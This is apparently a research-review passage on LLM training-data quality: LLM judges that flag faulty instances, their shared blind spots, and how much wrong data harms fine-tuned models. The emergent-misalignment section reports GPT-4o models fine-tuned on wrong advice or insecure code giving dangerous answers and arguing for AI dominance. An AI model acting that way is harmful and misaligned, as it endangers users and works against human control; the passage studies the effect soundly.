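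With Google's Gemma 4 31B as the judge, a simulated reviewer had to check about 20% of the FOLIO formulas before 90% of the set was correct. For MALLS, checking 5% was enough. If the reviewer had started from the original formulas and checked them in random order, reaching 90% would have required checking 76% of either set.

These savings come from both the order of review and the model's own corrections. Checking 5% of the instances can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, so at least 85% of the MALLS formulas must have been correct before the reviewer began. Only 58% were correct in the original data, which means the model's replacements account for at least 27 of the 32 points gained. By the same calculation, they account for at least 12.5 of the 32.5 points gained on FOLIO.

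Gemma rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. A low false alarm rate matters most when errors are rare. At an error rate of 5%, the example detector described earlier had a precision of 14%, but lowering its false alarm rate from 20% to 3% would raise this to 51%. The researchers also ran the procedure on 213 formulas known to be correct, and the models' replacements spoiled at most 5% of them. That loss is small in a dataset with many errors, but in one with a 2% error rate, unchecked replacements could do more harm than good.

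Prompts that told the model to assume the formula was wrong, or to choose "uncertain" whenever it had doubts, gave significantly worse results than neutral prompts. The simulated reviewer is also unrealistically accurate, since it corrects every formula perfectly. The two people who prepared the corrected data initially disagreed about whether a formula was right in 9.1% of FOLIO and 7% of MALLS. The researchers recommend checking a new model on a small hand-marked sample before relying on its judgments.

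### Shared blind spots

A judge may accept an error because it would have made the same one. If a language model writes that 34 divided by 5 is 6.4, a similar model may well accept it. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* offers some evidence of this. In a variant of the procedure, the model discarded the original formula, wrote a new one and judged that instead. The formulas it accepted were correct 84% of the time, compared with 93% when it judged the original formulas. Part of this gap arises because the averages include the error-free set, where accepting an original formula is always right.

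Related models do not make all the same mistakes. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same trained checkpoint, yet CriticGPT found many bugs in ChatGPT's code. A model can be better at finding faults in a finished answer than at writing one, or the reverse. A judge from another developer might help, although combining models did not improve detection on ReaLMistake. For sums and code, running the calculation or the program is safer than relying on a judge.

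### Recalling a fact instead of checking the instance

A judge can also reach its verdict from memory, without using the text in front of it. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) studied this in models that repair tables. Some rows of a film table gave a range of years instead of a single year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 91% of the years when the films had their real names, but only 18% when the researchers replaced the names with invented ones. The ranges were unchanged, and taking the middle year would have been right for 167 of the 190, so the model had apparently been recalling release dates.

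Models also changed entries that were correct for the task because they relied on memorized facts. When the table assigned a different director to a well-known film, commercial models changed 68% to 100% of these entries to the real director. When explicitly told to rely on the table, they changed 0% to 40%. A model judging instruction data could make the same mistake. For example, if a question is about a short story that gives a real person a different job, the correct output follows the story, but a judge that relies on memory would flag it.

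Other instances require the judge to recall facts. Many Alpaca questions come with no passage, so a judge without tools can find a false statement only if it knows the relevant fact. The prompt should therefore specify that a supplied passage takes priority over outside knowledge. A team can test whether the judge complies by changing the names in a few instances and checking whether its verdicts change.

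### Mistaking style for error

Judges may also penalise valid variation. Bhushan and colleagues used a rating scale that gave half of its points to clarity and usefulness, and they removed any pair that lost a point, so a correct but terse answer could easily fail. This may be acceptable for a team that wants a small set of polished examples, but it inflates the error count and makes the remaining data more uniform. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics may remove some human biases from ratings while adding consistent new ones.

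Detailed guidelines reduce the problem. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, leaving the extended guidelines out of the prompt led Llama 3.3 to make more marks per text (3.4 instead of 2.4) and lowered its F1 score against the researchers' own marks from 0.20 to 0.11. Requiring a quoted passage and a reason for each flag also makes complaints about style easier to recognise, though the reasons need checking. In that study, only about half of the models' explanations were fully correct. GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error and then explained that it agreed with the data, and a reviewer can dismiss such a flag from the explanation alone.

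## Whether removing errors improves the trained model

A detector can be good at finding what people call errors without improving the trained model. The tests described so far mostly compare its ranking with errors that people marked or planted. To find out whether cleaning helps, a team has to train the model once on the original data and once on the cleaned data, then compare the results.

The two kinds of test can give different results because a wrong instance may do little harm. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to solve school mathematics problems and kept 594 solutions with wrong final answers. The much smaller Gemma-2-2B solved 40% of new problems after training on them. It solved 38% after training on 594 of the large model's correct solutions, and 29% after training on 594 correct solutions written by people. The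 team also read a few solutions closely and found only minor problems in six of ten with wrong answers, but fundamental flaws in four of ten with right answers. One solution counted some combinations of courses more than once and still reached the correct total of 9 by luck.

Training on a correct instance can also harm a model. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* cites earlier evidence that a model hallucinates more after training on knowledge it had not absorbed in pretraining. In removal experiments, the accuracy of the error marks also did not match the benefit of removing the marked instances. Retraining without the summaries that Contrastive Error Attribution marked sharply reduced invented names, although more than half of those summaries had no detectable error. In EVADE, removing the errors that people had found lowered a classifier's F1 score.

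### Scattered and systematic errors in DONKII

Weber-Genzel and colleagues ran a small retraining trial. They combined the 17 faulty tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions with 100 other tasks and trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on the resulting 6,985 instances, about 8% of which had errors. They then trained a second model with the erroneous instances replaced by corrected ones from the same tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the first model scored 35.7 on ROUGE-L and the second 35.9. The first model even gave correct answers to instances that had wrong answers in its training data, though the paper doesn't report how often.

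The trial was unlikely to show much harm from errors in the training data. The evaluation excluded every task used in training, so a fault in one task could lower the score only if the model carried it over to other tasks. For example, a model that had learned to answer "1" when the options are A to D would score no lower unless it did something similar on other tasks. The paper also doesn't report how much scores varied between training runs, so the difference of 0.2 could be due to chance.

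The published T0 model, which other researchers had trained on P3, reproduced an error from one of its training tasks. One P3 template asks whether two questions have the same meaning, yes or no. By mistake, every training output for this template was an empty string. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues prompted the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 with this template, it always returned an empty string.

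A simple calculation helps to explain the difference. Suppose that for one kind of prompt, a share q of the training outputs are wrong, and nothing in the prompt indicates which ones. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the data, so the right answer gets a probability of 1 − q. If the wrong outputs are divided evenly among k different answers, each gets q/k. The right answer remains the most probable as long as

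1 − q > q/k, which means q < k/(k + 1).

If all the wrong outputs give the same answer, the model switches to it once they exceed half of the total, but if they are split evenly among nine answers, the right answer stays ahead until 90% of outputs are wrong. This calculation ignores the memorisation of individual wrong answers. Every output for T0's template was wrong, so the model had no right answer to learn from it, although this was only one of about 2,000 templates in P3. The 17 faulty tasks in the T5 trial averaged 34 marked errors among roughly 60 instances each, so many of these tasks still contained correct outputs.

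The share of wrong outputs within a task therefore probably matters more than their share of the whole dataset. Average precision ignores this because it weights every error equally. A detector that finds 100 errors scattered over 100 tasks scores the same as one that finds 100 errors from a single broken template, but fixing the template is more likely to change the model's behavior.

### Four studies of wrong training data

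Four studies from 2025 and 2026 varied the share of wrong training data. Chandra and colleagues replaced some of the large Gemma model's correct solutions to competition problems with deliberately flawed ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) put errors into school mathematics solutions and trained OLMo-2-1B on them. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares wrong outputs with faulty inputs for three models, including Qwen2-0.5B. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong code and wrong advice about finance, health and law.

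| Model and task | What was wrong | Share wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, competition mathematics | Invented formulas and false steps, ending in wrong answers | 25%, 50%, 100% | Accuracy of 18%, 14% and 8%, against 23% with correct answers only |
| OLMo-2-1B, school mathematics | One of six kinds of error in the working, the final answer or both | 10% to 100% | Average accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% at 100% |
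| Qwen2-0.5B, questions about a passage | Answers taken from other instances | 20%, 30%, 40% | F1 of 60.9, 51.9 and 49.7, against 68.0 with clean data |
| GPT-4o, financial advice | Obviously wrong advice | 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% | 0, 0, 10, 51 and 72 dangerous answers out of about 100 |

Chandra and colleagues conclude that models tolerate moderate amounts of flawed reasoning, because training with 25% flawed solutions gave about the same accuracy as training on human-written ones (18% against 17%). But training on the large model's correct solutions gave 23%. The test had only 500 problems, so this five-point difference is about two standard errors, and the one-point difference from human-written solutions is weak evidence of a real gain. Tolerance also depended on the task. In Countdown, where a solution must combine given numbers to reach an exact target, training on wrong solutions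 gave 16% accuracy and training on correct ones gave 36%.

### Errors in the working and in the final answer

Misra and colleagues based the errors they inserted on real ones. They sorted 601 wrong solutions from an earlier version of their model and found six common types of error: an arithmetic error, an unsupported number, a wrong operation, a valid number in the wrong place, an extra step and a missing step. A script then inserted one of these into a correct solution and recalculated the later steps. For example, if the solution began with 6 × 2 = 12, the script might change it to 8 × 2 = 16 and carry the 16 through to the final answer.

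Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last. Solutions with correct working and a wrong final answer lowered accuracy most, followed by solutions with both wrong, then solutions with wrong working and the right final answer. This is partly because the test checked only the final answer. Still, scores that average token probabilities tend to miss a wrong final answer after correct working, which was the most harmful of the three combinations.

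After fine-tuning, the team trained each model further with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training made those with the correct final answer more likely. Average accuracy returned to about 60% regardless of how much of the data was corrupted, and the worst case ended only 1.83 points below the model that started from clean data. Accuracy before reinforcement learning was almost uncorrelated with accuracy after it.

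Some fine-tuning was still necessary. Reinforcement learning alone reached 35.0%, but fine-tuning first on eight three-line sums, all wrong (one gives 655 + 115 as 26), raised the result to 69.3%. Fine-tuning first on the full set of correct solutions gave 60.7%. Misra and colleagues infer that fine-tuning mainly taught the format of a solution, and reinforcement learning taught the reasoning.

This doesn't show that correct answers are unnecessary. The reinforcement learning used the complete, uncorrupted dataset, so correct answers repaired the damage from corrupted ones. This kind of reinforcement learning also requires answers that software can check, which rules out most essays, summaries and stories. The experiments cover one small model and one dataset, and they count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is correct.

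### Wrong outputs and faulty inputs

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that wrong outputs do far more harm than faulty inputs. The experiments fine-tune GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, answering questions about a passage, and English-to-French translation. No model lost more than about two points, and some improved slightly, even when 40% of the training instances had typing errors in about 10% of their input words or grammatical errors in about 15%.

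Stray text makes up more than half of the marked errors in the Alpaca part of DONKII. If stray text in an input is as harmless as a typing error, failing to detect it may have little effect on the trained model. But none of the experiments tested phrases such as "No input required", so this is a guess.

The effect of wrong outputs varied with the task. Reversing 40% of the sentiment labels reduced Qwen2's accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7%, not far above guessing. With two labels, all the errors fall on the same wrong answer, and the simple calculation above gives a tipping point of 50%. Replacing 40% of the translations with unrelated sentences, which were all different, lowered Llama-2's score by less than two points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. However, the wrong answers to the passage questions also varied, and Qwen2 lost 18 points on that task, so the calculation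 explains only part of the pattern.

Some of the scores are also erratic. Llama-2's F1 on the passage questions was 79.0 with 20% wrong answers, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%. A real effect of the errors is unlikely to reverse like this, so small differences between individual runs deserve little weight.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task begins to behave badly on unrelated ones. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which GPT-4-family models learned to write insecure code, then gave unsafe advice and argued for AI dominance when asked unrelated questions. Insecure code could pass an error check that tests only whether the output follows the instruction.

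To see how much wrong data this takes, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-4o for one epoch on sets of 6,000 instances with obvious or subtle errors. In financial advice, an obvious error might be telling someone to put all their money into high-risk stocks, while a subtle one might be calling municipal bonds essentially risk-free. A language model then judged the trained models' answers to unrelated questions, and the table shows the share it rated as harmful.

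| Share of training data wrong | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |

One model trained on financial advice that was 90% wrong told a user to pour water on a pan of burning oil. Models trained on wrong code gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions, whatever the share of wrong code, although models in the earlier experiments did. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that coding practice has little to do with human behaviour, but that doesn't explain why the earlier models changed. The published misalignment figures for health are identical to those for finance, so the health figures are probably a copying error.

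In their results section, Ouyang and colleagues say that training on data that is 10% to 25% wrong has insignificant effects, and their figures mostly support that. When 10% of the training code was wrong, 3% of the coding answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Models trained on financial advice that was 10% or 25% wrong gave no dangerous answers. In their conclusion, however, they warn that performance and safety drop dramatically when just 10% of the data is wrong.

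The number of answers rated "excellent" did fall sharply. For finance, it dropped from 89 out of 100 without fine-tuning to 16 with 10% obviously wrong data. It then barely changed as errors increased, with 14 at 25% wrong data and 17 at 50%, so the errors probably did not cause the drop. The models may have picked up a plainer style from the training answers. Fine-tuning a model on entirely correct data would have tested this, but the study did not do so. Its graphs use GPT-4o without fine-tuning as the point for 100% correct data.

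### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from studies using different baselines. A model trained on solutions, 25% of them flawed, looks fine next to one trained on human solutions but clearly worse next to one trained on correct solutions in the same style. Comparing it with the model before fine-tuning mixes the effect of errors with the effect of fine-tuning.

The models also differed widely in ability before training. GPT-4o already gave good or excellent answers to nearly all the questions on finance, health and law, so training was more likely to harm its answers than improve them. OLMo-2-1B solved only 22% of its problems in one attempt, so even flawed solutions could teach it something about the expected format. The number of epochs may matter too, because repeating examples can lead a model to memorise them. Ouyang and colleagues trained for one epoch,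 Misra and colleagues for four, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues for 30. No study varied all these factors separately, so their individual contributions are unknown.

Most of the errors in the four studies were also artificial. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which BERT performed well with random label errors but much worse with realistic ones that depended on the text. If the same is true of instruction data, natural errors could do more harm than an equal share of the artificial errors in these studies.

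### Repairing polluted tool-use data

*AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges data cleaning by the model trained on the cleaned data. One of its tasks gives an AI agent about 40,000 examples, each pairing a user's request and a list of available software functions with the correct function calls. The team had corrupted 42% of the examples in seven ways. Some calls had a missing argument or a number stored as text, which software can often detect by checking the call against the function's definition. Others used the wrong function or a plausible but wrong value. In some examples, the team had changed the request but not the call, so the agent had to compare their meanings to find the error.

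The agent didn't know which examples were corrupt and wasn't allowed to go through them one by one. It had to write code or use a small language model to select, repair or create up to 16,000 examples. A fixed procedure then trained Qwen2-1.5B on these examples and reported its score on 2,000 clean test examples. The agent could use this score to revise the data and try again, usually about ten times. At the end, the team ran a second test whose scores the agent never saw.

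| Training data | Visible test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection from the polluted data | 70.5 | 55.2 |
| Data prepared by seven frontier models (range of averages) | 80.8 to 82.0 | 57.3 to 59.4 |
| Selection from the data before corruption | 81.7 | 60.2 |

The agents closed at least 93% of the score gap between training on polluted data and training on clean data on the visible test, but only 41% to 84% on the hidden test. The visible scores are somewhat inflated because the team used them to choose each agent's best attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average on the visible test but came fifth of seven on the hidden one.

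These scores don't show how many errors the agents found. An agent could improve the model by deleting suspect examples, correcting them, or changing the mix of easy and hard requests. Deletion alone could have helped a lot, since about 23,000 examples were uncorrupted and the agent needed at most 16,000. Cleaning would be harder in a dataset where errors affect most examples of a rare task, because deleting them would also remove the task.

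### False statements from a fine-tuned adviser

*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* starts with a trained model's mistakes and traces them back to its data. The model is Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on 2,274 conversations about studying abroad, all written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. Software had checked the conversations for format, duplicates and empty fields, and all of them had passed the format check. Nobody had checked the facts, and more than a quarter of the answers in the earlier sample of 40 contained false claims.

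On 50 new questions, the fine-tuned model's answers were more similar to Gemini's than the original model's were. Another language model, comparing the answers without knowing which model wrote them, preferred the original's on 23 questions and the fine-tuned model's on 9. Similarity to the reference answers alone would have suggested that training had helped. But Gemini wrote both the reference answers and the training data, so the model could score higher by copying Gemini, whether or not Gemini was right.

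The author then compared some of the contested answers with official sources and found four in which the fine-tuned model made a false statement and the original model did not. The training data contained a similar error for each one. One of the false statements was that international students in Australia become eligible for Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months. The similar error in the training data was that they may be eligible after 12 months. In general, they are not eligible and must have private cover as a condition of their visa, so a student who followed the model's advice could breach that condition.

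The other matches are looser. The model described how to apply for a "Bachelor of Medicine" that Stanford doesn't offer, and the training data contained invented requirements for a degree with the same name at Oxford, whose medical degree has a different title. A template had combined degrees and universities regardless of whether the combinations existed. The match for a false claim about Harvard Medical School's entrance tests was a training answer about a data science degree that the school doesn't offer. These look like systematic errors of the kind that T0 learned, except that here the model learned to describe nonexistent programmes as real rather than to give one fixed output.

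The audit makes the training data a likely cause, but doesn't prove it. It covered only four questions, chosen from those on which the judge's accuracy scores differed, so it can't show how often either model is wrong in general. Fine-tuning might also have made the model more willing to state specific facts, whatever the quality of the data. To help separate these explanations, the author suggests comparing the two models on questions similar to training questions whose answers have been checked. If the fine-tuned model did worse only where the training answers were wrong, the data would be the cause.
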